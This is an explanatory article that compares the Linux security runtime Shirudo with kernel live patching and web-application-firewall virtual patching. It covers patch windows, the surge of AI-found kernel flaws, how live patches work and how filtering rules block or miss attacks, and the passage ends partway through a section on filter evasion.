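# Shirudo compared with kernel live patching and virtual patching

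## The time between disclosure and repair

OpenAI and the network equipment maker Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source security runtime for Linux, on 23 November 2026. It loads small signed programs into a running machine to block exploitation of a known flaw until the operator installs the fix. Its release raises the questions of what it adds to three older stopgaps (live patching of the Linux kernel, filtering of web requests, and security tools built on the kernel facility eBPF) and which part of the wait for a fix each approach can cover.

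The *patch window* is the time from when someone can exploit a flaw until a given machine runs the corrected code. Its length depends on the machine as much as on the flaw, so two servers with the same software can have windows that differ by months. A *stopgap* is any measure that makes a flaw harder or impossible to exploit before the corrected code arrives in the normal way.

### Stages of the patch window

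Six things have to happen before a flaw is repaired on a machine: someone learns of the flaw, it becomes public, developers write a fix, a distributor packages the fix, an operator installs it, and the operator restarts the affected service or reboots the machine. The order can vary, and the flaw sometimes becomes public before the fix and sometimes with it.

The first person to learn of a flaw may be an attacker. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that in May 2026 attackers were already taking over servers through a flaw in a LiteSpeed web-hosting plugin, and that the maker released an update two days after the initial reports. A researcher who finds a flaw first usually reports it privately to the maintainers, and the report joins a queue. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle reports on the Linux kernel's security list, wrote in a comment reproduced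 by Willison (2026) that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by April 2026, most of them correct. Many are duplicates. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds: AI-Detected Bug Reports Make Kernel Security List 'Almost Entirely Unmanageable'*, the kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers tend to find the same bugs with AI tools simultaneously, often on the same day. This weakens the case for keeping a report secret while someone prepares a fix, because an attacker with the same widely available tools can probably find the flaw too.

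Publishing a flaw shortens the time an attacker needs. In open-source software, releasing the fix also discloses the flaw, because anyone can compare the code before and after. Cimpanu reported that the Drupal project, which makes software for running websites, released a fix on a Wednesday in May 2026 and that attacks began that Friday. A working exploit for Copy Fail, a kernel flaw from the same spring, was public before Linux distributions had patches ready.

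A flaw may be disclosed and repaired before it receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard identifier for a recorded flaw. Many operators use the list of new CVEs to decide what to patch. In July 2026 the kernel team published 432 of them in two days. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, explained in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026) that the entries had sat in a public review queue for weeks, during a run of conferences and holidays. An operator who waits for a CVE before acting may therefore start weeks after attackers could first read the fix.

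*Upstream*, the project that maintains the original source code, is responsible for writing the fix. Somebody has to reproduce the fault, find its cause, change the code without breaking anything else and get the change past a reviewer. The kernel's security team now asks people who report a flaw to include a first attempt at a patch, as Kroah-Hartman notes in *LLMs and the kernel security process*. AI models can write such patches quickly, but he estimates that even the best are wrong a quarter of the time, so reviewers still have to check them.

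Most machines run a version of the kernel from a distributor such as Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, rather than upstream's own code. Distributors often stay on an older release for years, so they have to *backport* each fix, which means adapting it to their older code. They can also start late because, under the kernel's guidelines, researchers should not alert the distributors' private mailing list until upstream has accepted a fix, a rule quoted in Obenour (2025), in *Re: Linux kernel: eBPF vulnerabilities*. One small team that supports old kernels for industrial equipment reviews over 1,000 patches a month for possible backporting and looks at about 2,000 CVE entries a month for a single kernel version, according to LWN's *Leading items*. Canonical responded to the same pressure in September 2026 by moving its stable updates to a two-week cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds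 So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

Once the package is available, any further delay is on the operator's side. *Shirudo* (Bisi, 2026) lists the usual causes: maintenance windows, dependency checks, change management, old workloads that operators are afraid to change, and appliances that only a third party can update. *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the content delivery company Akamai, suggested updating whole fleets weekly but conceded that long testing procedures and contractual obligations make this hard for large organisations. Kroah-Hartman replied that Android, which updates billions of devices, proves continuous updating is possible, and that companies had neglected the matter for years. He is right that it can be done, but a database that serves paying customers often can't restart unnoticed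 the way a phone can overnight.

The restart is the easiest stage to forget. Installing an update writes new files to disk, but a program that is already running keeps executing the old code from memory. A service has to restart before it picks up the fix, and a kernel update normally requires rebooting the whole machine. Cloudflare updates and reboots the servers in its worldwide network on a four-week cycle. Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, in *shirudo: BPF live-patching infra for the agentic era*, compare that cycle with the 26 to 30 hours Cloudflare took to block Copy Fail on all its servers with an eBPF stopgap. Some machines never reach the last stage. In May 2026, for example, a botnet was attacking Asus devices through a flaw from 2018.

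### Flaws and fixes in 2026

AI has lengthened the queue at nearly all of these stages. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations a model called Mythos to search for flaws. Six weeks later Anthropic counted 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, of which 6,202 had, or seemed likely to get, a high or critical severity rating. Cimpanu reported that the searchers had confirmed more than 1,500 of the serious ones and that almost 100 had patches, or about one patch for every fifteen confirmed flaws. Six weeks is too short to show where that ratio will settle, but it does show that confirming flaws is faster than patching them.

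Fastabend and colleagues report that Linux kernel CVEs rose from about 50 a week to about 33 a day, citing Kroah-Hartman's talk at the Kernel Recipes conference in September 2026. A graph that Kroah-Hartman released before the talk fits those numbers well. According to *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026), it shows around 500 CVEs fixed per release in the 6.x series, more than 1,000 for version 7.0, 1,500 for 7.2 and nearly 2,000 by 1 September. A new release comes out every eight or nine weeks, so 500 per release is roughly 60 a week, and 2,000 is 32 to 36 a day. In May, partway through the rise, Kroah-Hartman put the rate at about 13 a day, according to LinuxTeck's *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* (2026).

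The 2025 rate is less certain than the later one. In *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, Kroah-Hartman gives 100 CVEs a week for 2025, twice the figure in the Shirudo slides. If his figure is right, the rate has a little more than doubled, whereas the slides imply that it has grown almost fivefold.

More CVEs do not mean that the kernel has become worse. Many of the flaws are old. Posting as gregkh, Kroah-Hartman wrote that version 5.15, from 2021, introduced more of them than any other release, and that the recent rise seems to come from some tools getting better at finding bugs. The threshold is also low, since a fix for anything that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability can receive a CVE. In another post, he wrote that the great majority of current cases are minor faults found by static analysis, the automated inspection of source code. The kernel team does not try to judge which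 flaws an attacker could exploit, and he considers this impossible to determine.

Whoever runs the machine therefore has to sort through the CVEs. They can automate part of this by comparing the files each CVE touches with the files used to build their kernel. Kroah-Hartman estimates that about 10 per cent of the CVEs remain on a normal system after this comparison. At 33 CVEs a day, that leaves about three a day to assess.

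Attackers have sped up too. Kroah-Hartman's slides give the mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. He does not define the starting point, which in such statistics is usually the flaw's publication or the release of a fix. A negative number means the average exploit came before that point. The missing definition is a reason for some caution about the figures, but their trend matches the LiteSpeed and Drupal cases. There are only guesses about how long the pressure will last. In July Kroah-Hartman expected at least 18 hard months. By November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, thought the surge of patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

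### The kernel, hooks and eBPF

Where a stopgap sits in the system determines how early it can act and what it can act on. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and all processes. Ordinary programs, such as web servers and text editors, run outside it in *user space*. They cannot reach the disk or the network directly, so they make *system calls*, which are requests to the kernel to open a file or create a network connection, for example. The kernel carries out each request or refuses it. A flaw's severity also depends on which side of this boundary it is on. An attacker who exploits a web server gains that server's rights, whereas an ordinary user who exploits a kernel flaw can gain control of the entire machine.

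A *hook* is a point in running code where an operator can attach another program to observe or change what happens there. The entry to a system call and the beginning of many kernel functions can serve as hooks. Adding code at these points used to require a developer to change the kernel's source or an operator to load a kernel module. A source change had to pass through a release and a distributor's packaging, the same slow route that a security fix takes. A kernel module is compiled code that runs with the kernel's full powers, so a mistake in it can crash the machine.

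eBPF is a way around both. Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo*, written by the team at Cisco behind several eBPF tools, traces its origin to the slowness of the first route. Messina, in *Analysis and Testing of eBPF Attack Surfaces*, describes it as a means of running programs inside the kernel within a sandbox, a confined environment that limits what they can touch. A tool in user space hands the kernel a small program, the kernel checks it, and if the program passes, the kernel attaches it to a hook and runs it whenever execution reaches that point. Nobody has to recompile the kernel or restart anything. Sisto (2025), in *On the security of eBPF Linux kernel extensions*, adds high performance to its attractions, and names monitoring and the enforcement of security rules among its many uses.

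The kernel's *verifier* checks each program before it runs for the first time. It works through the paths that execution could take and rejects the program if any of them might access memory outside its permitted bounds or might never finish. This guards against crashes and endless loops. The verifier does not check whether the program does anything sensible, so a program that refuses every new network connection can pass and cut a server off from its users. eBPF is also kernel code and has flaws of its own. The thread in which Obenour took part concerned eleven eBPF vulnerabilities that a researcher had reported in July 2025.

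### Three kinds of stopgap

In a hypothetical example, a web service copies the file name from each request into a 256-byte buffer without checking its length. An attacker sends a longer name that overwrites neighbouring memory and makes the service start a command shell, from which the attacker can run any command.

One remedy, used by kernel live patching, is to replace the faulty code in memory with a version that checks the length. This removes the flaw from the running process, whatever form the attack takes. But somebody must already have written the corrected function, and replacing code while a process is using it is delicate.

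A filter in front of the service, such as a web application firewall, can also block the input that triggers the flaw without changing the service. In this case, it would reject any request whose file name is too long. The filter has to see every request and read it exactly as the service does. If the attacker encodes the name in a way that the service decodes and the filter does not, the attack goes through.

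The last option is to deny an operation that the exploit needs. Here the kernel would prevent this service from starting a shell. The rule's author must know what an attacker has to do to exploit the flaw, but not which line of code is at fault. The rule does not stop an attacker who can manage without a shell, and it breaks the service if the service sometimes has a legitimate reason to start one. Security tools based on eBPF mostly work this way.

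Isovalent says Shirudo can block the path an exploit needs, replace vulnerable code, and make an attack visible. Detection alone is not a stopgap, because it leaves the flaw as easy to exploit as before, but an operator may learn from it that a stopgap is urgent.

Five questions separate the approaches in practice:

1. Must a fix already exist? If it must, the approach cannot help while upstream is still working on one, however quickly it acts afterwards.
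2. What must the operator have installed beforehand? A tool that needs a reboot to set up is of little use to a machine that lacks it on the day the flaw becomes public.
3. What does it change? The answer may be the code in memory, the traffic that reaches the program, or the operations that the kernel permits.
4. What can it break? A stopgap that stops a service from working may cost more than the attack it prevents, particularly when the attack is only a possibility.
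5. How does the operator remove it? Once the real fix is running, the stopgap protects nothing and can still get in the way, and taking it out may be harder than putting it in.

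## Kernel live patching: replacing the faulty function in memory

Kernel live patching applies the actual fix to a running kernel. A *live patch* is a kernel module that contains corrected versions of one or more functions and redirects calls from the faulty versions to them. The machine doesn't have to reboot, so programs keep their open files and network connections.

Take a hypothetical driver with a function that stores a device's label in a 64-byte field. The original function copies as many bytes as the caller asks for. The fix adds two lines:

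```c
int set_label(struct widget *w, const char *src, size_t len)
{
        if (len > sizeof(w->label))    /* new */
                return -EINVAL;        /* new */
        memcpy(w->label, src, len);
        return 0;
}
```

Without the check, a user who supplies a 200-byte label overwrites 136 bytes of the memory after the field. If those bytes include the address of a function that the kernel will call later, the user can make the kernel jump somewhere else. With the check, the user gets an error instead. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* page, many fixes add a boundary check or some locking without otherwise changing how the function behaves towards the rest of the system.

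### From a source fix to a module

Building a live patch requires the source patch and the exact source code of the running kernel. A speaker at the Southern California Linux Expo (2022) also recommended using the same compiler and options as the original build. A different compiler may produce different machine code for functions that the patch doesn't change, and those functions would look like part of the fix.

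Poimboeuf (2025), in *livepatch/klp-build*, introduced a script that automates the rest in five steps:

1. Build the original kernel, with every function in its own section of the output and a checksum for each function.
2. Apply the source patch and build the kernel again with the same options.
3. Compare the two builds and extract the functions whose machine code differs.
4. Link these functions with some start-up code to form a kernel module.
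5. Run a finishing step on the module to undo damage done by the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces together.

Some compiled kernel functions contain their own line number in the source file. Adding two lines near the top of a file changes that number in every such function further down, so they all seem to have changed when the two builds are compared. The script avoids this by keeping the original line numbers during the second build, as Molnar (2025) explained in *objtool changes for v6.19* when submitting the script for the mainline kernel.

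Comparing the two builds is more complicated than reading the names of the changed functions off the source patch, but it finds functions that the patch can miss because of *inlining*. Compilers often copy the body of a short function into the functions that call it, to avoid the overhead of a call. If the compiler has copied `set_label` into the driver's request handler, redirecting calls to `set_label` would leave the faulty copy in the handler in use. The source patch does not mention the handler, but the handler's machine code differs between the two builds, so the comparison finds it and the live patch replaces it too.

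### Loading the module and redirecting calls

The module contains the new functions and a list of the functions to replace, grouped by the part of the kernel they belong to. When an operator loads the module, the kernel looks up the address of each old function by name. It also fills in the addresses of any private functions and data that the new code uses, which an ordinary module could not reach. If a step fails, the kernel rejects the whole patch. The only exception is for drivers that are not loaded yet. The kernel patches their functions when they load.

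The redirection uses *ftrace*, the kernel's function tracer. When developers build a kernel with ftrace, the compiler leaves room for a call at the start of nearly every function, so that an operator can record when the function runs. Live patching puts its hook in that space. In the example, the driver still calls the old `set_label`. Before the function does anything, the hook passes control to a small handler, which changes the address where execution will resume. The processor then runs the new `set_label` with the original arguments and returns to the driver.

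The redirection has to happen at the very beginning of the old function, before it has altered its arguments or its stack, the memory in which it keeps its local data. A hook in that position lets the callers stay as they are. There may be hundreds of them, and some may reach the function through an address stored in memory, which would be hard to find and change. Functions without a hook can't receive a live patch. These include the functions that implement ftrace itself, since redirecting them would create an infinite loop.

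The next request with a 200-byte label fails. But the live patch doesn't repair memory that an attacker corrupted an hour earlier or remove an intruder who is already on the machine.

### Moving tasks to the new code

When the module loads, some *tasks* (the kernel's term for threads of execution) may be in the middle of the old function. This hardly matters for a bounds check, because a task already in the old `set_label` finishes it, and its next call goes to the new one.

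Other fixes are unsafe if a task runs a mix of old and new functions. Suppose a fix changes where a lock is taken, from `update` to a helper that `update` calls. A task that entered the old `update` already holds the lock. If it then calls the new helper, the helper tries to take the lock again and waits forever for its own task to release it.

Linux prevents this by switching one task at a time. Each task uses only the old versions or only the new ones, and it switches when it is not inside any function that the patch replaces. During the transition, the ftrace handler checks whether the current task has switched and selects the matching version. A child process starts in its parent's state, and an interrupt handler uses the state of the task it interrupted.

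The kernel first tries to switch the tasks that are asleep. It examines each task's stack, which shows the functions the task has entered and not yet left. If none of the functions being patched is on the stack, the task can switch immediately. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this switches most or all tasks on the first attempt, and the kernel repeats the check periodically for the others. The check only works on processor architectures where the kernel can read stacks reliably.

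A task can also switch when it returns from the kernel to user space, because it has then left every kernel function. An ordinary process therefore stops using the faulty code by the end of its current or next system call. Idle processors switch at a separate point in their waiting loop.

The transition usually takes a few seconds, but it can continue indefinitely if a task sleeps inside an old function and never wakes. Every 15 seconds the kernel sends the remaining tasks a fake signal, which interrupts or wakes them without delivering an actual signal. An operator can look up which tasks are blocking the transition, or cancel it, which returns all tasks to the old code. The operator can also force the transition, but this can harm the system, and the operator is supposed to get clearance from the patch's distributor first. After a forced transition the module can never be unloaded safely,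 so the kernel disables its removal, and the operator should plan a reboot.

Because tasks switch to the new code one at a time, old and new code run side by side in different tasks for a few seconds. If a fix changes the meaning of data that the tasks share, a task running the old code can misread what a task running the new code has written. Consistency within each task does not prevent this, so the fix's author has to find a way for the two versions to coexist.

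### From Ksplice to the mainline kernel

Ksplice was the first system to patch a running Linux kernel, according to a history of the field by Heinlein Support, a German Linux company. It began as a master's project at MIT, described in Arnold's *Ksplice* (2008). The project's first public announcement, *A system for rebootless kernel security updates* (2008), emphasised that nobody had to prepare the running kernel in advance. An operator could start with an ordinary source patch and the matching source code. Ksplice briefly stopped the whole kernel and checked whether any task was inside a function it was about to replace. If one was, Ksplice let the kernel continue and tried again.

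Arnold and Kaashoek (2009) tested Ksplice on all 64 significant security patches for the 32-bit x86 kernel from May 2005 to May 2008. Ksplice could apply 56 of them (88 per cent) without anyone writing new code. The other eight needed an average of about 17 extra lines each. With those lines added, Ksplice could apply all 64 patches without a reboot.

"Significant" here excludes flaws that merely let someone crash the machine. *Ksplice and kreplace* (Corbet, 2008) gives a count of 65 patches for nearly the same period and describes them as the ones that did not concern denial of service. The evaluation is good evidence that most serious fixes were small, self-contained changes to code, but weaker evidence about what an operator could expect to receive in 2026. It involved converting 64 patches from three years. If one in eight of the roughly 33 CVEs a day in 2026 needed handwritten code,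 somebody would have to write and test about four such additions every day, although many of those CVEs are too minor to live patch.

Oracle now runs Ksplice as a service. The Linux distributors Red Hat and SUSE developed their own systems, kpatch and kGraft. The *livepatch* system in the mainline kernel combines the two. It switches tasks individually, including on return to user space, as kGraft does, and inspects stacks, as kpatch does. For years, the mainline kernel could load live patches but had no tool to build them, so distributors used the tool from the kpatch project, which began in 2012. Poimboeuf's script is a complete rewrite of that tool, and according to Molnar it draws on more than 12 years of experience maintaining kpatch.

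Later figures for the share of fixes that can become live patches are similar to the one for Ksplice. SUSE states in its current documentation that it releases over 95 per cent of qualifying fixes as live patches. A fix qualifies if the flaw scores at least 7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), or if it concerns stability or data corruption. SUSE gives neither the number of fixes nor the period, so nobody can check the figure, but it counts patches that a distributor releases rather than patches that a research team could make. *AutoPatch* (2024) reports that its tool could fix 56 of 62 flaws in a test on small embedded devices, which run much simpler operating systems than Linux. Of the other six fixes, two changed data structures or macros, and some changed too many functions at once.

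Other distributors disagree about how much to live patch. Oracle advertises in *Eliminate disruptive reboots by updating your system with Ksplice* that customers can apply all important kernel security updates without rebooting. Writing for Canonical in *Mythbusting the scope of Livepatch protection*, Patel (2025) says that live patching 90 to 95 per cent of vulnerabilities would be impractical and could hang machines. Both companies sell a live patching service, so neither is neutral. Their claims also differ in scope, since Oracle's covers important updates, while Patel's covers all vulnerabilities, including the many that are not worth the risk of changing a running kernel.

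### Fixes that are difficult to convert

Code is easy to replace because the kernel can keep both versions in memory and choose between them, but changing the layout of existing data is harder. Suppose the developers fix the example by enlarging the label field from 64 to 256 bytes. A running kernel may have thousands of device entries in memory with the smaller field. If the new function writes a 200-byte label into one of these, it causes the overflow that the fix was meant to prevent.

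Live patches can get around this with a *shadow structure*, a separate piece of memory that holds the new field and is found through the original entry. The person preparing the patch has to change every place that creates, deletes or uses the entry. Corbet called this tiresome, saw a significant chance of new bugs, and noted that searching for the shadows could slow the code. The work is manageable if it is rarely needed. When a developer on the mailing list asked whether Ksplice could handle a new field in the structure that describes each task, one of the most heavily used in the kernel, Elhage (2009) replied in *Ksplice updates for Ubuntu 9.04 Jaunty* that the most recent patch of that type required about 40 lines of new code.

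Sometimes the data structure stays the same but existing entries contain a wrong value. CVE-2008-0007 arose because some drivers failed to set a protective flag on areas of memory. Correcting the drivers helped only with areas they created afterwards, so the Ksplice developers added a function that ran once, while the kernel was stopped, and set the flag on all existing areas. The author guide for kpatch describes a similar facility and gives an example in which the live patch fixes CVE-2016-5389 by changing a network setting in place.

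A live patch can arrive after the code it replaces has already run. Oracle encountered this with a flaw in the driver for Intel's i915 graphics hardware. The source fix was simple, but it changed code that runs when the driver loads. On a machine that has been up for weeks, replacing that code has no effect until the driver loads again. Oracle's engineers inspect every patch for such problems, even where the build is completely automatic.

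Many of the kernel's background threads run a loop for as long as the machine is on. The function that contains the loop is always on the thread's stack, so if a fix changes that function, the thread never reaches a point where it can safely switch to the new version. Other live patches then have to wait, because only one can be in transition at a time.

In other cases a live patch is possible but not worth it. TuxCare, which runs the live patching service KernelCare, skipped the fixes for Retbleed, a flaw in how processors predict the path of a program. It judged that a medium-severity flaw affecting only certain hardware did not justify fixes that might make the kernel slower and less stable.

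Live patches can also conflict with tools that use the same hooks. If a tracing tool's probe on a function's return goes through ftrace, the probe and a live patch for that function cannot be loaded together, and whichever comes second fails. A probe inside the old function stops working once calls go to the new one. Red Hat's *Applying patches with kernel live patching* warns customers not to use such probes during or after loading a patch, which may not take effect until they remove the probes. Many eBPF security tools depend on probes, so an operator who also uses live patching has to test the two together. Compatibility with tracing and BPF was still on the agenda of the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Live Patching MC* (2026) in October 2026.

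### The wait for a written fix

A live patch shortens the end of the patch window but does little for the beginning, because somebody normally has to write the fix first. According to Canonical's *Patch lifecycle*, its security team passes reports of kernel flaws to the kernel team, which ranks them and writes the ordinary patches. A third team then develops live patches from these, starting with the simple ones. Canonical warns that a live patch can be much more complex than the patch it comes from. Oracle likewise produces a new kernel release and prepares the live update to match it.

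The wait for a fix can be long. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,946 fixed kernel bugs that Google's automated testing system syzbot had found. The median time to a fix was 55 days when the fix was in a different part of the kernel from the crash, and 33 days otherwise. These medians probably overstate the wait in an emergency, because developers deal faster with a flaw that attackers are using than with an average syzbot report. But the Copy Fail exploit came before the distributions' patches, so a live patch that depends on those patches would also have come too late.

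A first fix may also be wrong. Bai and colleagues found that at least 4.1 per cent of the fixes corrected an earlier fix in the same collection. A live patch made from an incomplete fix leaves the same gap, so the distributor has to issue another patch.

Supporting many kernels also adds to the work of live patching. Bai and colleagues describe a three-line fix that developers carried into seven stable versions of the kernel. A live patch has to match the exact revision of the running kernel, not just its stable version, because it relies on the layout of the functions and data in that build. A distributor that released a kernel every two weeks and supported each one for a year would have to build and test every live patch for about 26 kernels, for a single product on one type of processor.

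A live patch does not have to contain the official fix. Poimboeuf's script accepts any source patch, so an operator with enough skill could write a replacement for `set_label` that always returns an error. This would disable labels and block the attack until the official fix arrived. The operator would be responsible for building, testing and signing the module, and Red Hat does not support live patches from third parties.

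A live patch needs testing because it is a kernel module and, unlike an eBPF program, does not go through a verifier. Canonical first loads each patch in a virtual machine and runs the kernel's regression tests. It then releases the patch in phases, for example to 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the users on its free tier, before offering it to paying customers. Each machine reports its health one, five and fifteen minutes after applying the patch. If many machines report errors, Canonical can withdraw the patch, and machines that already have it stop applying it. The phased release protects paying customers from faulty patches but makes them wait longer for fixes.

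The distributor also signs its live patches. Corbet pointed out in 2008 that live patching uses the same techniques as a *rootkit*, malicious software that hides in the kernel by altering its functions. A machine therefore needs a way to distinguish a live patch from an attack. Canonical's client checks the file's checksum and the module's digital signature before loading it, and SUSE delivers its live patches as signed packages.

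### What the distributors' services cover

The main services all patch only the more serious flaws, and all stop supporting a given kernel after some time. The time limits vary more between services than the severity limits do.

| Distributor | Fixes that can become live patches | Time on one kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SUSE | Flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more; bugs that affect stability or corrupt data | 13 months |
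| Red Hat | Selected flaws rated important or critical | 6 months, or a year with extended support |
| Canonical | Flaws rated high or critical that are practical to patch in memory | About 6 months, by recommendation |
| Amazon | Security flaws and critical bugs | Up to 3 months |

The Amazon figure comes from AWS's *Kernel Live Patching on AL2023*, which covers Amazon's own Linux distribution. For machines that use Canonical's live patching, Patel recommends updating the kernel and rebooting every May and November. For Red Hat's standard customers, the period can also end when Red Hat releases the next minor version of the system, after which they get no more live patches for the old one.

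Live patching postpones reboots and lets the operator choose when they happen. SUSE calls its live patches temporary measures until a proper kernel update and a reboot. They contain only critical fixes, so less serious faults remain until then. Reboots are particularly important for fixing the many minor faults, since an attacker can sometimes combine several of them.

Live patching requires little preparation. The operator needs a subscription or package, and can add the service to a running machine on the day it is needed if the machine already runs a kernel for which the distributor builds live patches. SUSE and Red Hat provide an empty live patch for a new kernel, so the first real one arrives as an ordinary update. Each patch is cumulative, containing all the earlier fixes for that kernel. The distributor therefore does not have to test every combination of fixes, but operators cannot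 choose individual ones.

Undoing a live patch is less convenient than applying one. The mainline kernel can disable a live patch by moving all tasks back to the old code, but not every distributor supports this. Red Hat requires customers to uninstall the package and reboot. Canonical also considers a reboot the safest way to undo a patch. SUSE has a command that returns to the previous live patch, but advises caution if the kernel has already logged errors. A company that chose live patching to avoid reboots may have to reboot anyway if a patch causes problems.

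These services cover little outside the kernel. Canonical's service does not patch user-space libraries such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption, or glibc, the standard C library that nearly every process uses. Oracle can patch both in running programs on Oracle Linux, and SUSE also covers some important libraries. None of these services can patch a flaw in a web application or its framework, so the operator needs another way to block the attack.

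## Virtual patching: blocking attack requests before they reach the application

A *virtual patch* is a filtering rule that blocks input that would trigger a known flaw, without changing the vulnerable program. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, defines it in its *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* as a layer that enforces a security policy and prevents and reports attempts to exploit a known vulnerability. According to OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices*, the term comes from makers of intrusion prevention systems, which filter many kinds of network traffic. It now mostly refers to rules in a *web application firewall* (WAF), which inspects and filters web requests before they reach an application.

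A WAF can be a plug-in for the web server, a separate proxy in front of it, or a service such as Cloudflare's, which receives a website's traffic and passes it on. With a proxy or a service, the operator doesn't need to log in to the machine that runs the application or have its source code. Virtual patching therefore works for appliances that only a supplier can update. It can also often be used before anyone has corrected the code, because the author of the rule only has to know what a malicious request looks like.

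Traffic must pass through the WAF, which also needs the site's encryption key or certificate to read encrypted requests. OWASP advises operators to install the WAF in advance so that they don't have to seek approval for new software during an attack.

### How a WAF reads a request

A web request has an address, which may include parameters, and headers, which contain information such as the name of the browser. Some requests also have a body, which carries the contents of a form or an uploaded file. The WAF splits the request into these fields. Browsers write some characters as codes, such as `%20` for a space, so the WAF has to turn the codes back into characters before it checks the fields for attacks.

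The firewall then applies its rules. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical rule as a field, an operator, a value and an action, such as "if this parameter contains this text, block the request." A rule can also log the request or make the user solve a CAPTCHA.

Most WAFs come with generic rules for common types of attack. The best-known free collection is the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), which has about 700 rules and often runs on the open-source WAF ModSecurity. Each rule that matches adds points to the request's score, and the WAF blocks the request when the score reaches a threshold. A virtual patch is usually one or two extra rules for a particular flaw.

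*Rethinking Web Application Firewalls* (2026) reports that ModSecurity with the full CRS added an average of 4.6 milliseconds to each request. This made the test server, which only echoed requests, more than six times slower. The same delay would add less than 5 per cent to the time for a page that otherwise takes 100 milliseconds to produce, and a single virtual patch would add only a tiny fraction of that delay.

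A rule can use a *denylist*, which describes bad input and lets everything else through, or an *allowlist*, which describes valid input, such as an eight-digit number, and rejects everything else. OWASP considers denylist rules quicker to write but easier to evade.

### A rule for one parameter

Suppose a hotel's website has a page where guests find their booking by surname. The application pastes the surname into a database query:

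```sql
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

The apostrophes mark the beginning and end of the name. If the surname itself contains an apostrophe, the database takes it as the end of the name and reads the rest as part of the command. An attacker can use this to add a condition that is always true, and the page then lists every guest's booking. This is an *SQL injection*, after the language of the query. The proper fix is to send the surname to the database separately from the command. Until the developers have made that change, the operator could use a denylist rule:

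```
if    path equals "/bookings/find" and surname contains "'"
then  block
```

This rule causes a *false positive* when a guest called O'Brien looks for a booking and gets an error page. It also allows a *false negative*, an attack that gets through. Suppose the application accepts the same form in JSON, a common data format in which a sender can write any character as a numeric code. If the WAF doesn't decode these codes, it misses an apostrophe written as one, and the application then decodes it and builds the dangerous query.

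The operator could switch to an allowlist of letters, spaces, hyphens and at most one apostrophe, which would let O'Brien find the booking. But an attacker can write an always-true condition using only letters and follow it with two hyphens, which make many databases ignore the rest of the query, so the rule must also forbid double hyphens. If the rule counts only A to Z as letters, it will also reject names with accents, such as García.

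If the page asked for an eight-digit booking number, a simple rule could reject anything other than eight digits, and no SQL command fits that format.

*WAPP* (2026) measured this difference with a system that learns allowlists from a site's traffic. On two deliberately vulnerable test applications, its rules blocked 33 to 47 per cent of legitimate values in text fields, but none in number fields and other fields with a narrow format. The system accepts a punctuation mark in a field only if at least 90 per cent of the values it learned from contain that mark. In the hotel example, it would reject the name O'Brien unless nearly all the guest names it learned from contained an apostrophe.

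This strictness guards against malicious training data. When the researchers turned off the safeguards and made 0.5 per cent of the training requests for a login field malicious, the resulting allowlist let through half of the test attacks. They also had a language model write rules from clean data. On the login field, false positives fell from 38 out of 50 legitimate values to none, and the rule still blocked all ten attacks. On a comment field, false positives fell from 39 to 13, but two of the ten attacks got through.

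### From analysis to removal

An operator first works out which versions and settings are vulnerable, what input triggers the flaw, and whether a filter could recognise that input. OWASP considers virtual patching ideal for injection flaws, where the malicious input looks different from normal input. It is much less useful for a flaw that, for example, lets a customer open other people's invoices by changing the invoice number in the URL. Each of those requests looks normal, and the WAF has no record of who owns which invoice.

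The rule should cover the whole flaw rather than match the text of a published exploit, which an attacker can easily change. OWASP then recommends running the rule for a period in logging mode, in which the WAF records the requests the rule would block but lets them through. From the log, the hotel would learn that its rule would block O'Brien's request.

The flaw remains exploitable during this period, which is a problem if attacks have already begun. Running the rule on stored requests is a quicker test, but it only works if the operator has been keeping complete requests, including their bodies, and such logs can contain personal data. Even ordinary WAF logs can be sensitive. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a user whose password resembles a system command. Every login triggers a rule, and the WAF writes the password to its error log.

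The operator enforces the rule by changing its action from logging to blocking. If the rule still blocks legitimate requests, the operator can write an exclusion that turns it off for only one field on one page.

OWASP argues that virtual patches need less testing than ordinary updates because they don't change the application's code, and that companies should approve them in advance, as they do with antivirus updates. It also argues that halving the exposure in ten minutes is better than removing it completely in 48 hours. This second argument makes sense for automated attacks that try the published exploit and move on to the next site, but is less convincing for an attacker who has chosen a target and can try variations until one works.

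Once the corrected application is running, the operator can delete the rule. This is easier than removing a live patch, because neither the application nor the machine has to restart. OWASP recommends checking regularly for unneeded rules, but notes that many operators keep them because the WAF logs attacks better than the application does. Keeping a rule does little harm if it never blocks a legitimate request. The hotel should delete its first rule, since it would keep blocking O'Brien's requests after the flaw has been fixed.

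### Why filters miss attacks

The false negative in the hotel example arises because the WAF and the application parse the same bytes differently. To search for such differences systematically, Akhavani and colleagues took attacks that every WAF in their study blocked and altered the structure of the requests without changing the malicious text. They sent 373,670 of these altered requests through five widely used WAFs to applications built with popular web frameworks, and counted a success only if the application could still read the malicious text.

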